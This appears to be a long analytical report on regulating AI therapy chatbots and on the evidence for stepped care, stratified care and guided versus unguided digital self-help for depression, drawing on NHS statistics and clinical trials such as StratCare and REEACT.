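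Ruder (2026), in *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots*, still counted seven states on 10 November. Tennessee hardly belongs among them, since it allows a chatbot to operate if it doesn't pose as a professional. The other six ban AI therapy itself, though Rhode Island's law does not take effect until 1 January 2027. Moen (2026), in *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots*, lists six states, leaving out Colorado and Maine but including Utah, which allows therapy chatbots if they disclose that they are AI and protect users' data. Moen lists only laws whose text he could read on an official source. California's governor vetoed an AI psychotherapy bill, according to The Professions Cloud's *California Vetoed Its AI Therapy Bill (SB 903)* (2026).

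Vermont's wording is closest to the Centre for Mental Health's position because it bars AI from delivering care independently. Illinois appears to go further, because its exception for professional approval covers treatment plans but not conversations. A service there probably could not offer a therapy chatbot even if a clinician read every exchange.

But these laws don't restrict most unsupervised use. Newsday reports that many of them don't cover general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, which their makers don't explicitly market as therapy. Some therapy apps have blocked users in states with bans, but those users can still use ChatGPT.

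### When no human is available

The main objection to requiring a human in every step is that many people would get no support, because no human is available to provide it. Part of the answer is that the human need not be a therapist. A trained practitioner who spent ten minutes a fortnight reviewing each user's scores, and gave 20 hours a week to this work, could follow 240 people at once, far more than a therapist could treat. This might make oversight affordable in a rich country. The objection still holds in the poorest countries, which have so few staff that almost everybody would be left out.

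Some supporters of human care reply that a poor substitute does harm by weakening the demand for real services. People who get some relief from a chatbot may stop asking for therapy, and a government that can point to a chatbot may hire fewer therapists. Gilbert fears that AI self-care will become a "demand management tool", by default or by design, and thinks this is already happening in the United States.

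His evidence is KFF's finding that uninsured people use AI for mental health advice more than insured people do. But that could also be because they already had no care when they turned to AI. Mind's finding that most users had chosen chatbots instead of formal support fits the reply better, though it relies on users' own accounts of what they would otherwise have done. In the same survey, 84% thought it important to have human support alongside AI, so using a chatbot has not generally stopped people from wanting help from a person.

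Some evidence also supports the other side. *The Digital Mirror* reports a trial with 60 participants in which 93% of those given a chatbot entered care within three months, compared with 70% of the control group. If the groups were equal in size, the difference is about seven people. Gilbert himself cites a preliminary study in which an NHS self-referral chatbot helped increase referrals among Asian and Black British people. That chatbot led directly to a human service, which apps downloaded from an app store usually do not.

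The evidence so far does not support the reply as a general claim. Whether a chatbot reduces demand probably depends on whether it leads users to further care, and user surveys can't show what happens to budgets or staffing. Researchers could use the state bans as a test by comparing how many people start therapy in Illinois and in neighbouring states without a ban, although ChatGPT is available in all of them and would blur the result.

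## The case for matching people to a level of care at the start

The third position is that unsupervised AI suits some people and not others, so a service should match each person to a level of care before treatment starts, rather than apply one rule to everybody, whether that rule is open access or a human in every step. Someone who has felt low since losing a job might do well with a chatbot that takes them through CBT exercises. A person who has flashbacks after an assault probably needs a trained therapist, and a month with the chatbot first would only delay that.

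Matching people to a level of care at the start is called stratified care, and the argument for it predates AI chatbots. Its supporters think that starting nearly everyone on low-intensity treatment fails a group of patients whom services could have identified at the outset. An unsupervised chatbot is an even less intensive first step than guided self-help, so if they are right about guided self-help, their objection applies more strongly to AI. But if services can't tell in advance who needs more care, there is less reason to require an assessment before people try a chatbot.

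### What happens after a referral

The results of NHS Talking Therapies show how a large stepped system performs. NHS England's *NHS Talking Therapies, for anxiety and depression, Annual reports, 2025-26* (2026) covers the year to 31 March 2026, and its *NHS Talking Therapies Monthly Statistics Including Employment Advisors, Performance June 2026* (2026) covers a more recent month.

| | 2025–26 | June 2026 |
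|---|---|---|
| Referrals received | 1.81 million | 158,140 |
| Referrals that entered treatment | 1.17 million | 109,209 |
| Referrals that finished a course of treatment | 674,683 | 58,029 |
| Recovery | 50.1% | – |
| Reliable recovery | – | 48.1% |
| Reliable improvement | – | 68.5% |

The 48.1% for June does not mean that results got worse, because reliable recovery is a stricter test than recovery.

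All three percentages leave out anyone who did not finish a course. Two sessions are enough to count as finishing, according to *Update on the Improving Access to Psychological Therapies programme in England*, yet only 58,029 of the 160,175 referrals that ended in June (36%) had finished a course.

About half of the 674,683 courses finished that year ended in recovery. That is about 338,000 recoveries, or fewer than one for every five referrals. The people referred that year are not exactly the same people who finished, because someone referred in March may finish in July. But the number of referrals hardly changed from the year before, so the comparison should be roughly right.

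Some of the other four-fifths finished treatment and improved without recovering. Others were unsuitable for the service, got better while they waited, or found one session of advice was enough. But services have no final score for people who never start treatment, and patients with missing scores have tended to do less well than the rest. The recovery rate among everyone referred is therefore probably below 50%, but nobody knows by how much.

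Some of these losses may result from poor matching of patients to care. *The 2018 UK NHS Digital annual report*, a commentary on an earlier year's figures, found that 60% of people referred did not complete their first two appointments. It raises the question of whether the right patients were reaching the service, since a third of them had no specified problem on record.

A 50% recovery rate is not in itself evidence against starting patients on low-intensity treatment, because many patients don't recover with high-intensity therapy either. *The clinical effectiveness of stepped care systems for depression* (2015), a review of 14 studies, found recovery rates mostly between 40% and 60%, so the English results are typical. To judge the stepped approach itself, we need to compare it with another way of organising treatment.

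### How well stepping works in practice

van Straten, Hill and colleagues, in *Stepped care treatment delivery for depression*, pooled ten randomised trials with 4,580 patients. After six months, patients in stepped care were better off than those in usual care by 0.34 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.20 to 0.48). With a standard deviation of 6 points on the PHQ-9, that is an average difference of about two points.

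Usual care was a weak comparison. The researchers had found the patients by screening, and in most of the trials they either did not tell the GP that a control patient was depressed or did not report whether they had. Many control patients probably got almost no treatment, and van Straten and colleagues say their result shows that stepped care is "better than doing nothing".

Only two of the ten trials moved patients through treatments of rising intensity, which is what stepped care normally means. Their average effect was 0.07. In the other eight, patients who made poor progress changed or added treatments, such as antidepressants or problem-solving therapy, in no fixed order of intensity, and the average effect was 0.41. Van Straten and colleagues consider it too early to treat this difference as support for matching. Two trials are very few, and the difference depends heavily on one Chilean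 trial with an unusually large effect.

A fairer test would compare stepped care with high-intensity therapy for everyone. *Stepped Care for Depression* (Hill, 2016) reports a pilot of such a trial with 66 patients. About a third of the stepped-care group moved up to high-intensity therapy, and depression scores fell by nearly the same amount in both groups (13.4 and 13.6 points). If that held in a larger trial, most patients could start with low-intensity treatment without doing worse. Hill estimated that a definitive trial would need 606 patients.

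In ordinary services, the proportion of patients who step up varies a great deal. *The Role of Practice Research Networks (PRN)* cites an analysis by Gyani and colleagues of the English programme's first year, in which the median service stepped up 28% of its patients. *Determinants of patient-reported outcome trajectories and symptomatic recovery* reports that 33.1% of 28,810 patients in two NHS trusts in 2018 changed intensity during treatment, but that figure includes people who stepped down.

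Patients can also leave before anyone moves them to more intensive care, or turn down a second treatment after the first has failed. Van Straten and colleagues could not tell from the trials they reviewed how many patients needed to step up or how many of those did. In Hill's pilot, some patients who had little confidence in their ability to manage declined all therapy or dropped out.

Services that step up more patients seem to get better results. *Transparency about the outcomes of mental health services (IAPT approach)* compared areas of England in 2015–16. Recovery rates were highest where many patients had low-intensity and then high-intensity treatment, and lower where many had only low-intensity treatment. Differences in patients' average starting scores did not explain this. Better-run services could still explain some of the difference, but the finding suggests that services could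 improve results more cheaply than with stratified care if they kept starting patients on low-intensity treatment and stepped them up more reliably.

*Impact of a progressive stepped care approach*, an observational study of one service, goes further and argues that even patients with severe scores may do better where most people start at step 2. It says clinicians send complicated cases straight to a therapist because of beliefs that the evidence increasingly calls into question. The study didn't randomise patients, so other differences between the groups could explain its results.

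Sorting at the start also assumes that an assessment can reveal who will need more care. In *Exploring Stepping-up in a Stepped Care Model of Service Delivery*, Horn found that patients at the pilot site for the English model who later stepped up did not differ significantly at assessment from those who had only one kind of treatment. None of the information that the service collected predicted stepping up. A better questionnaire or a larger sample might have revealed a predictor. Stepping up is also an imperfect measure of who needed therapy, because it depends on staff decisions and available places as well as need.

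### Who should skip the low step

The simplest way to sort people is by diagnosis. English services already do this for post-traumatic stress disorder, social anxiety disorder and body dysmorphic disorder, in which a person is preoccupied with a flaw in their appearance that others barely notice. No low-intensity treatment for post-traumatic stress disorder or social anxiety disorder has good enough evidence.

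The rule is easier to understand given what the treatments involve. In eye movement desensitisation and reprocessing, a therapy for post-traumatic stress disorder, the patient recalls the traumatic memory while following the therapist's moving hand or a similar prompt. The therapist has to judge how much of the memory the patient can tolerate at once. In CBT for social anxiety disorder, patients test their fears about how others see them, which requires other people.

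Many users value the freedom from judgement they feel with a chatbot, and this would appeal most to people with social anxiety, whose main fear is what others think of them. They could find the chatbot a great relief and use it to avoid the situations they would have to face in treatment. Their GAD-7 scores might not show this avoidance.

More severe depression is different, because low-intensity treatments for depression do exist. Self-help requires concentration and initiative, which severe depression tends to take away, and a few weeks on an inadequate treatment do more harm when someone already can't work or look after their children. How much severity changes the effect of self-help is disputed, so this rule has weaker support than the one for trauma.

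These rules affect relatively few people. Post-traumatic stress disorder was the main diagnosis of only about 3% of patients in the trial described in the next part. Services need another way to choose a level of care for patients whose diagnosis doesn't determine it.

### The StratCare trial

*Stratified Care vs Stepped Care for Depression* (Delgadillo, Ali and colleagues, 2021) tested an algorithm that sorts patients by their chances of recovery. The trial included 951 patients at four NHS Talking Therapies services in northern England. The researchers randomised the 30 assessing clinicians rather than patients, because a clinician who used the algorithm with one patient might apply what they had learned to the next.

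Every patient had a telephone assessment, which took about 40 minutes on average, and clinicians in both groups entered the answers into the same application. For half the clinicians it only stored the data, and they chose a treatment under the usual stepped-care rules. For the others, it made a recommendation in real time:

1. It estimated the patient's probability of full remission after treatment. The inputs were depression and anxiety scores, how far the problem interfered with daily life, personality traits, employment status and ethnicity.
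2. It classed patients with a poorer outlook as "complex" and the others as "standard".
3. It recommended high-intensity therapy for complex cases and low-intensity treatment for standard ones, except that patients with disorders such as post-traumatic stress disorder went straight to high-intensity therapy whatever their outlook.

The clinician and patient then discussed the recommendation and decided together. Their decision matched the algorithm's recommendation for 90% of patients. In the stepped-care group, clinicians never saw a recommendation, and their choices matched what the algorithm would have recommended for 63% of patients, not much better than chance.

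| | Stratified care | Stepped care |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 583 | 368 |
| Started with high-intensity therapy | 286 (49%) | 79 (21%) |
| Had high-intensity therapy at any point | 332 (57%) | 107 (29%) |
| Average number of sessions | 7.1 | 5.8 |
| Reliable recovery on the PHQ-9 | 52.3% | 45.1% |
| – standard cases | 58.3% | 48.3% |
| – complex cases | 39.4% | 33.8% |

The recovery figures include only patients who scored at or above the PHQ-9's clinical cutoff at the start. A difference of seven percentage points means about one more reliable recovery for every 14 patients. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.03), but the true benefit could be much smaller. Recovery from anxiety did not differ clearly between the groups.

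Stratified care cost £104.50 more per patient. The researchers estimate a 50% chance that it is good value if a service will pay £1,320 for each additional patient who reliably improves, and a 90% chance if it will pay £3,050. At the trial's prices, the extra cost for all the courses of treatment finished in England in 2025–26 would be about £70 million. Finding enough therapists might be the bigger problem, because the share of patients who had high-intensity therapy nearly doubled.

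#### Did the matching make the difference?

Delgadillo and colleagues had expected complex cases to benefit most, because the algorithm selected those patients for more intensive treatment. But the clear improvement was among standard cases. The trial had only 225 complex cases, so it could easily have missed a real benefit for them. It therefore doesn't show that they gained less, but it leaves the main idea behind the algorithm unproven.

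Delgadillo and colleagues acknowledge that patients in the stratified group may have done better simply because more of them had high-intensity therapy. This could apply to standard cases too, since the group had only 160 complex cases and at least 126 of the 286 patients who started with high-intensity therapy were therefore standard ones. To separate this effect from that of the algorithm's matching, a trial would need a third group in which just as many patients got high-intensity therapy but the algorithm did not choose them.

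Sorting patients by prognosis also has a general weakness, because a patient with a poor outlook may do poorly with any treatment. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a complex patient has a 30% chance of recovery with guided self-help and 35% with a therapist, while a standard patient's chances are 50% and 62%. If only one place with a therapist is free, the algorithm gives it to the complex patient, whose chance of recovery rises by 5 percentage points, even though the standard patient's would have risen by 12.

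To get the most recoveries from a limited number of therapists, a service should rank patients by *p*(high) − *p*(low), the difference between their chances of recovery with high-intensity and low-intensity treatment. StratCare ranks them by a single overall chance of recovery. A service might still give high-intensity treatment to the patients who are worse off, out of fairness, but that reason doesn't show that the algorithm finds the right treatment for each patient.

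Stepped care may also have done badly in the trial because the services seldom stepped anyone up. Of the 289 patients in that group who began with low-intensity treatment, only 28 (10%) went on to high-intensity therapy, although more than half of the group's depressed patients did not reliably recover. Some of them had dropped out, so could not be stepped up. Even so, the trial compared stratified care with stepped care as those four services practised it. Stepped care would have done better in the comparison if the services had offered high-intensity therapy to everyone still at caseness, as NHS England asks.

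#### Limits of the design

The researchers measured final outcomes at each patient's last treatment session. Since high-intensity therapy lasts longer, patients in the stratified group had more time to improve before their final score, and the researchers did not follow up either group afterwards. They also included only patients who attended at least one session after their assessment. Stratified care sent more people to therapies with longer waiting lists, and anyone who gave up during that wait would not appear in the results.

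Patients in the stratified group also had higher depression scores at the start (16.1 against 14.5), and more of them were unemployed, which probably made recovery harder. The researchers adjusted for the starting PHQ-9 score. About 95% of the patients were White, so we can learn little from the trial about how well an algorithm that uses ethnicity works for patients of other ethnicities.

#### StratCare-2

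A larger trial should deal with some of these problems. University of Sheffield's *StratCare-2* describes a trial, funded by the National Institute for Health Research, that compares the algorithm with usual stepped care and follows patients for 18 months. TrialX's *StratCare Trial 2*, a copy of the trial's registry entry dated 1 August 2026, lists it as still recruiting. The target is 1,252 patients from 16 services. The main outcome is the PHQ-9 score 12 months after a patient joins, so neither group can benefit from a later final score.

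An earlier copy of the entry, on the website Syfrah, gave 30 November 2026 as the planned end of the study. A patient who joined in August 2026 won't reach the 12-month point until August 2027, so complete results are unlikely before then. StratCare-2 also has only two groups, so it may again be hard to tell whether any benefit comes from better matching or from more therapy. Comparing services that already send different shares of patients to high-intensity therapy might help separate the two.

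### Could AI do the sorting?

In the StratCare trial, the AI recommended a level of human care based on a clinician's interview. Nobody received treatment from a chatbot. Advocates of open access want people to be able to skip the clinician's interview, so combining open access with matching requires a way to sort people without a clinician.

People can answer all of StratCare's questions about themselves, and a chatbot could ask them in a few minutes. But the algorithm was trained on patients who had already reached a service and been treated by its staff, so it estimates how well people do with that treatment. How well someone does with a chatbot might depend on other things, such as whether they are still using it after the first week. An algorithm can't be trained to predict who does well with a chatbot until someone follows chatbot users and records their outcomes.

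Diagnosing someone is harder to automate than calculating a score. StratCare's rule for post-traumatic stress disorder works only if someone has recognised the disorder, and people who come for help with sleep may not mention an assault unless a skilled interviewer makes it easy. Earlier chatbots overestimated and underestimated how serious cases were. Newer models may do better, but the evidence would have to come from real users who leave things out.

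English services already give AI a smaller part in this process. NICE allows Limbic Access and Wysa's referral assistant to gather information before an assessment, but allows Wysa as a treatment for depression only in research. Treating the two uses differently makes sense because if an intake tool misses something, the clinician can still find it in the assessment, but with unsupervised treatment there may be no later conversation with a human.

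The evidence that makers of these intake tools must collect over three years could also help answer the question about sorting patients by level of care. If services recorded the level of care that the intake answers indicated and the one the clinician chose, researchers could see how often the two disagreed and which patients the tool missed. They would also have to follow patients' outcomes to find out which was right.

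Some errors are certain, and they cost different people different things. Suppose that 1,000 people open a therapy chatbot and 200 of them ought to go straight to a therapist. An AI sorter identifies 80% of those 200 and correctly clears 80% of the other 800. (These numbers are again invented.)

| | Sorter recommends a therapist | Sorter clears for the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Needs a therapist from the start | 160 | 40 |
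| Could start with the chatbot | 160 | 640 |

Half of the 320 people whom the sorter sends to a therapist could have started with the chatbot. In a clinic, an assessor would notice many of these mistakes, though this would take some time. The 40 people whom the sorter wrongly clears are worse off, because they have been given what looks like a professional judgement that a chatbot is enough for them. If someone later reviews their progress, the mistake may last only a few weeks. Without a review, they could be worse off than if the chatbot had made no recommendation.

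In a more modest version, the chatbot could ask three questions before starting, about traumatic events, fear of other people's judgement and how well the person is managing at work and at home. It could then explain which answers suggest that they should see a professional, without trying to predict their outcome. In England, it could suggest that they refer themselves to NHS Talking Therapies. They would be free to ignore the advice, as StratCare's patients were. Some people with no time for a 40-minute assessment might answer these questions.

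Matching people to a level of care at the start works only where there is a service to refer them to. In the poorest countries, a chatbot that turns away someone with post-traumatic stress disorder is unlikely to get them to a therapist any sooner. Even if a therapist would help them more, excluding them there makes sense only if the chatbot would harm them.

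## What human guidance adds to digital self-help

Supporters of open access and people who want a human in every step disagree partly about how much a human guide adds to digital self-help, which trials can measure. An unsupervised first step is defensible for anyone who gains little from a guide. But if nearly everyone gains a lot, an unsupervised step gives people a worse treatment than they could have had, at least where there are enough guides.

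The best long-run evidence is on iCBT, which researchers have tested with and without guides since the early 2000s. These are fixed programmes, typically of about eight prewritten lessons, not conversational AI. A chatbot may do better or worse than an unguided programme, but the iCBT trials can show how people do without human help and how much less they benefit than people with a guide.

### The average difference

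Karyotaki, Efthimiou and colleagues (2021), in *Internet-based Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Depression*, pooled trials in adults with depression from 12 countries. They obtained data on 9,751 people from 39 of the 42 eligible trials they found up to January 2019. They analysed 8,107 of these people and excluded the rest, mostly because their scores couldn't be converted to the PHQ-9.

Karyotaki and colleagues used individual patient data network meta-analysis. An ordinary meta-analysis averages the results that each trial published. This one used each participant's own scores and characteristics, so the team could examine whether guidance helps some people more than others, a question few single trials are big enough to answer. It is called a "network" meta-analysis because it also included trials that had never compared guided and unguided programmes with each other. Against a waiting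 list, guided programmes lowered PHQ-9 scores by 3.3 points and unguided ones by 2.5, which implies that guidance lowers scores by a further 0.8 points. This subtraction is fair only if the two sets of trials were otherwise similar, and the team found no systematic differences between them.

Only five trials compared guided and unguided self-help directly. In those trials, the estimated benefit of guidance was 0.6 points, with a confidence interval that included zero. Combining direct and indirect evidence gave an estimate of 0.8 points (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 1.4).

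| Advantage in PHQ-9 points | After treatment | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided over unguided | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Guided over usual care | 1.7 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| Unguided over usual care | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

One point on the PHQ-9 is the difference between sleeping badly on more than half the days and sleeping badly on several days. A patient would hardly notice the average difference of 0.8 points, which is far below the 6 points that count as reliable change. But guidance made a larger difference for some people. With a guide, 48% of people at least halved their score, compared with 37% without one. That is about one more person in every nine, and that person's score might fall from 14 to 7.

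By six months, the advantage of guidance had almost disappeared, though only eight trials followed people for that long. Depression often lifts within a year, so people without a guide may have caught up, and some in either group may have found other treatment. If guidance mainly speeds up recovery, it is still useful to someone whose job is at risk this month, but less useful than the result straight after treatment suggests.

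The trials also show how much people improve without any programme. Average scores fell by 5.0 points with unguided iCBT and by 5.4 points with usual care. These raw averages come from different sets of patients, so they don't contradict the 0.9-point advantage in the table. But someone whose score drops by 5 points while using an app would probably have seen much of that drop anyway, and can't know this from their own score. Surveys on whether a chatbot helped its users have the same weakness.

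### Who gains from a guide

Of the characteristics that Karyotaki and colleagues could examine, the severity of depression at the start most affected how much guidance helped. For people with PHQ-9 scores of 5 to 9, guidance added little or nothing. Above 9, guided programmes did better than unguided ones, and the gap grew with severity. The team illustrates this with four fictitious patients.

| Starting PHQ-9 | Patient | Guided over unguided | Unguided over usual care |
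|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | Single woman of 35, unemployed | 2.2 points | 1.1 points |
| 14 | Single woman of 41, employed | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 10 | Man of 55 in a relationship, employed | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| 8 | Man of 65 in a relationship, not in ordinary employment | −0.2 | 1.2 |

The last column barely changes, which means that, according to this model, a severely depressed person benefits about as much from an unguided programme as a mildly depressed one. But one point is very little for somebody who starts at 25, and that person could have gained three times as much with a guide. Severity is therefore not a reason to withhold the programme when no guide is available. It is a reason to provide a guide when there is one, because more severely depressed people miss out on more by going without.

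Response rates show a similar pattern. Among people with moderate depression, 46% of those with a guide responded, compared with 39% of those without one. For moderately severe depression, the figures were 55% and 40%. The paper gives that difference as 13 points, so one of the three numbers must be wrong.

Guidance seems to add little for people whose symptoms are just below caseness. The evidence for unguided self-help is therefore strongest for people whom NHS Talking Therapies mostly doesn't treat. It supports offering unguided self-help openly to the public more than using it to replace guided self-help at step 2. However, Karyotaki and colleagues warn that the estimates for mild symptoms are too imprecise to rule out a worthwhile benefit from guidance.

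There are other reasons to be cautious about applying these results to chatbots. The analysis excluded smartphone-only programmes, which are the most similar to today's therapy apps. Most of the trials also recruited volunteers from the general public. *Improving Adherence and Clinical Outcomes in Self-Guided Internet Treatment* found that self-guided results were approaching those with a therapist, but it limits that conclusion to people attracted to online trials. It also describes the benefit as following a structured diagnostic interview with a therapist.

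There is less evidence for anxiety. *Efficacy of a brief online intervention in reducing excessive worry*, a randomised trial, found that guided and unguided versions both had large effects in reducing GAD-7 scores compared with a waiting list, but only the guided version clearly improved sleep and depression as well. *New Insights and Effectiveness of Digital Interventions for Health Anxiety* found fairly consistent benefits from guided programmes and more varied results from unguided ones. However, the unguided programmes ranged from 12-week courses to a single 12-minute session, so the programmes differed in much more than guidance.

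### Content and encouragement

"Guidance" covers several things, and a programme's lessons also matter. In *Dismantling, optimising and personalising internet cognitive-behavioural therapy for depression*, Furukawa, Suganuma and colleagues tried to separate these effects. They broke the treatments in 76 trials into 17 components and estimated how much including each one changes PHQ-9 scores. Their method assumes that each component has the same effect whatever else the programme contains.

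Behavioural activation, in which people plan and carry out activities they are likely to find rewarding, lowered scores by 1.8 points (95% credible interval 0.8 to 2.9). Relaxation training raised them by 1.2 points (0.2 to 2.3), which suggests that it may do harm in depression, perhaps by displacing something more useful. The evidence on cognitive restructuring, in which people examine and revise their negative thoughts, was inconclusive. If these estimates are roughly right, the choice of exercises can matter more than whether there is a guide. A chatbot that gets a depressed user to arrange a walk with a friend may do more good than one that leads them through muscle relaxation, and the user is unlikely to know which is better.

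Furukawa and colleagues also separated three kinds of support. Automated encouragement consists of fixed prompts to continue. Human encouragement has the same purpose but comes from a person, who doesn't discuss the treatment itself. Therapeutic guidance deals with the content of the treatment, for example by commenting on an exercise. The researchers don't list therapeutic guidance among the components with evidence of an effect on symptoms. This doesn't show that guidance is useless, because estimates for single components are imprecise and guided programmes often include encouragement too.

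Encouragement seemed to keep people in treatment. Combining human and automated encouragement cut the odds of dropping out to about a third (odds ratio 0.32, 95% credible interval 0.13 to 0.93). If half of all users would otherwise drop out, the combination would reduce that to about 24%, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 48%. The estimate rests on 15 trials and does not show whether automated prompts would work as well without human contact.

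### People who get worse

A small average gain could hide harm to a minority. Karyotaki, Kemmeren and colleagues looked for such harm in 13 trials with 3,805 people (*Is self-guided internet-based cognitive behavioural therapy (iCBT) harmful?*, 2018). Of those offered an unguided programme, 5.8% showed reliable deterioration in depression, compared with 9.1% of those in control groups, such as waiting lists or usual care. None of the characteristics the researchers tested, including age, sex, education and severity, predicted who would get worse.

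This is good evidence that unguided self-help does not generally make depressed people worse. Karyotaki and colleagues suggest it as a first step and as an alternative to "watchful waiting", in which a GP monitors a patient without treating them.

Dropout is the main weakness. In the unguided groups, 28% of participants never gave a final score, compared with 22% of the controls. The researchers estimated the missing scores by assuming that people who left had fared like similar people who stayed. By a rough calculation, the unguided groups' advantage would disappear if about one in six of their dropouts had reliably deteriorated while dropouts from the control groups did no worse than other controls. That is more than twice the rate among those who stayed, but it is quite possible, since getting worse is one reason people give up.

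An earlier analysis of guided programmes found a deterioration rate of 3.6%, compared with 5.8% for unguided ones, but it covered different trials, so the comparison is loose. At the unguided rate, about 58 of every 1,000 users will get reliably worse, fewer than if they had been left alone. Even if the rates were the same, guidance would make a difference to care, because a guide has a chance to notice the people who get worse and offer them something else.

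### In English general practice

Trial volunteers have usually sought out an online programme, whereas patients in ordinary care may simply accept what a doctor offers. *Computerised cognitive behaviour therapy (cCBT) as treatment for depression in primary care* (Gilbody, Littlewood and colleagues, 2015) reports REEACT, a trial of two such programmes in ordinary care. It recruited 691 patients with PHQ-9 scores of at least 10 through 83 general practices in England. One group had usual care from their GP. The other two also had a programme, either the commercial Beating the Blues or the free MoodGYM. Both programmes had done well in trials by their developers, and NICE had endorsed them.

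Most patients tried the programmes, and few got far.

| | Beating the Blues | MoodGYM | Usual care only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 210 | 242 | 239 |
| Logged in at least once | 83% | 77% | – |
| Median sessions completed | 2 of 8 | 1 of 6 | – |
| Finished, of those who started | 18% | 16% | – |
| PHQ-9 of 10 or more at four months | 50% | 49% | 44% |

Neither programme worked better than usual care at four months. Technicians phoned patients every week to encourage them and solve computer problems, but the calls totalled about six minutes per patient and did not deal with the therapy.

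Usual care was a demanding comparison because about four in five patients in each group received medication for depression. Also, 19% of the usual-care group said they had used some kind of computerised CBT, which would have narrowed any difference between the groups. The result for MoodGYM is compatible with a benefit of about one PHQ-9 point, roughly the average in the pooled trials. REEACT is therefore stronger evidence about how much patients use these programmes than about how well the programmes work. It found that most depressed patients who get a programme from their GP, with almost no help, abandon it after a lesson or two.

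For *Patient experience of computerised therapy for depression in primary care* (2015), Knowles, Lovell and colleagues interviewed 36 patients. Some could not accept psychological therapy without personal contact, while others liked the anonymity and being able to choose when to use the programme. A chatbot might satisfy some of the first group because it replies, but others in that group would still miss having a person there.

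#### Adding phone calls

*Telephone-supported computerised cognitive–behavioural therapy* (Gilbody, Brabyn and colleagues, 2017) reports REEACT-2, a later trial from the same research programme that tested whether more support would help. All 369 general practice patients were given MoodGYM, and half were randomised to receive eight phone calls as well. The callers were graduate-level support workers with one day of training. In the 30- to 40-minute first call, they explained CBT and helped the patient choose goals. The next six calls, of 10 to 20 minutes each, dealt with motivation and obstacles, and the last covered what to do next. For support, the other patients had only a helpline number and a booklet.

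| | With calls | Without calls |
|---|---|---|
| Completed two or more sessions | 46.2% | 29.1% |
| Completed all five main sessions | 19.4% | 10.4% |
| PHQ-9 of 10 or more at four months | 36.2% | 51.6% |

In REEACT-2, patients who had the calls scored 1.9 points lower on the PHQ-9 at four months (95% confidence interval 0.5 to 3.3). That is more than double the average benefit of guidance in the pooled trials, which included REEACT-2. These patients started with an average score of 16.6, so the larger benefit is consistent with guidance helping more when depression is more severe. At 12 months the difference was 0.9 points and no longer statistically significant.

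Among patients who returned the questionnaire at four months, the calls led to about one more person scoring below the cut-off for every six or seven who received them. If each patient takes two hours of a support worker's time, getting one more person below the cut-off takes about 13 hours, roughly the length of one patient's course of therapy.

More than half of the patients with phone support still completed fewer than two sessions. A few extra lessons probably don't account for the whole benefit, and the conversations themselves may have helped. To test this, a trial would need a group that had the calls without MoodGYM.

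Gilbody and colleagues conclude that health systems should not offer unsupported programmes as part of stepped care. They would still make the programmes directly available to people outside clinical services, while expecting small benefits. The severity results imply something close to this. Their position supports limited open access, so that people with milder symptoms can help themselves, but it counts against a health service sending patients to an app and treating step 2 as done.

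### Prescribed apps in Germany

Germany has gone further than England in making digital self-help part of ordinary care. Doctors and psychotherapists can prescribe approved health apps, and statutory health insurers pay for them. Patients with proof of a diagnosis can also apply directly to their insurer. Patients may work through these apps alone, but they usually have a diagnosis first.

*Efficacy of prescription-eligible digital health applications for depression and generalized anxiety disorder* (Schmitz, Frey and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the trials behind the permanently approved apps. Across 17 depression trials with 3,869 people, the apps beat the control conditions by 0.49 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.65). With a standard deviation of 6 points on the PHQ-9, that would be about 3 points, considerably more than the effect in REEACT. Only two trials covered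 generalised anxiety disorder, and their results differed too much to combine usefully.

The depression results also varied widely. About 82% of the variation between trials reflected real differences in effect rather than chance. The true effect in a new trial could plausibly lie anywhere from 1.11 standard deviations in favour of the app to 0.14 against it. Twelve of the 19 trials in the review tested one app, Deprexis, so the average mostly describes that app. Two of the eight approved apps had no eligible published trial.

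Schmitz and colleagues judge every trial to be at high risk of bias, mainly because many participants dropped out and the rest rated their own symptoms knowing which treatment they had. The manufacturer was involved in every trial, if only by supplying the app. They consider the overall quality of the evidence for depression at the end of treatment very low. Beating the Blues and MoodGYM had also looked effective in their developers' trials before REEACT.

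The review's pooled effect stayed almost the same (0.47) when it excluded guided interventions, but the remaining trials still included people who had human support. The review removed only one trial, with 64 people. It kept the largest trial, of Deprexis with 1,013 people, in which participants who started with PHQ-9 scores above 9 had human support, as Karyotaki and colleagues note. The result therefore doesn't measure the effect of apps without guides or show that guidance matters little.

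Two of the trials are more informative because each tested the same app with and without a guide. In a small trial of Deprexis, guided users improved by 11.2 points more than people on a waiting list on the Beck Depression Inventory, a 63-point scale, and unguided users by 7.7 points more. For the Selfapy depression course, the differences were 13.7 points with a guide and 11.8 without. Guidance helped somewhat in both trials, but unguided users still got most of the measured benefit over waiting.

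The review pools trials, some from before the prescription scheme began, rather than results from ordinary prescriptions. It therefore doesn't show how many German patients open or finish the app their doctor prescribes, the figures one would most want after REEACT.

### What a guide does, and what AI could do

*Does human support add value to persuasive design-based digital mental health interventions?* describes a model that sorts support by the failure it addresses. The user may be unable to operate the programme, may stop using it, or may not apply its lessons in daily life. Stepped care also depends on noticing when the user gets worse, which the model leaves out.

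Technical help is the easiest of these for AI to provide, and probably the least valuable, judging by the technicians' calls in REEACT. Keeping people going is harder. Guides do this partly by holding patients accountable. A patient does the exercise by Tuesday because somebody will ask about it then. It also seems to matter that the guide makes contact first, as the support workers in REEACT-2 did by ringing their patients. In *Evaluation of the effectiveness of a 7-week minimal guided and unguided cognitive*, a trial of a stress-management app for students, a human coach was available by chat but mostly waited for questions. Only 60.5% of the students offered a coach ever wrote to them, mostly about organisational or technical matters, and the group did no better than students without a coach.

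Most chatbots also wait for the user to start. Developers could easily make them send the first message, but we don't know whether people feel answerable to software. Someone who would be embarrassed to tell a support worker that they hadn't opened the programme can simply dismiss a notification. Many users value chatbots because they don't feel judged by them, but that may also make chatbots easier to ignore.

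A conversational AI's clearest advantage over a fixed programme is that it can correct mistakes. Suppose an exercise asks for evidence for and against the thought "I'm useless at my job", and the user writes, as evidence for it, that they feel useless. Most fixed programmes would accept the entry. A human guide would point out that a feeling isn't evidence and ask what the person's manager said last month. A language model can do the same within seconds, at any hour, provided it challenges the entry instead of just agreeing with the user. At least one trial has compared AI and human feedback on this kind of exercise.

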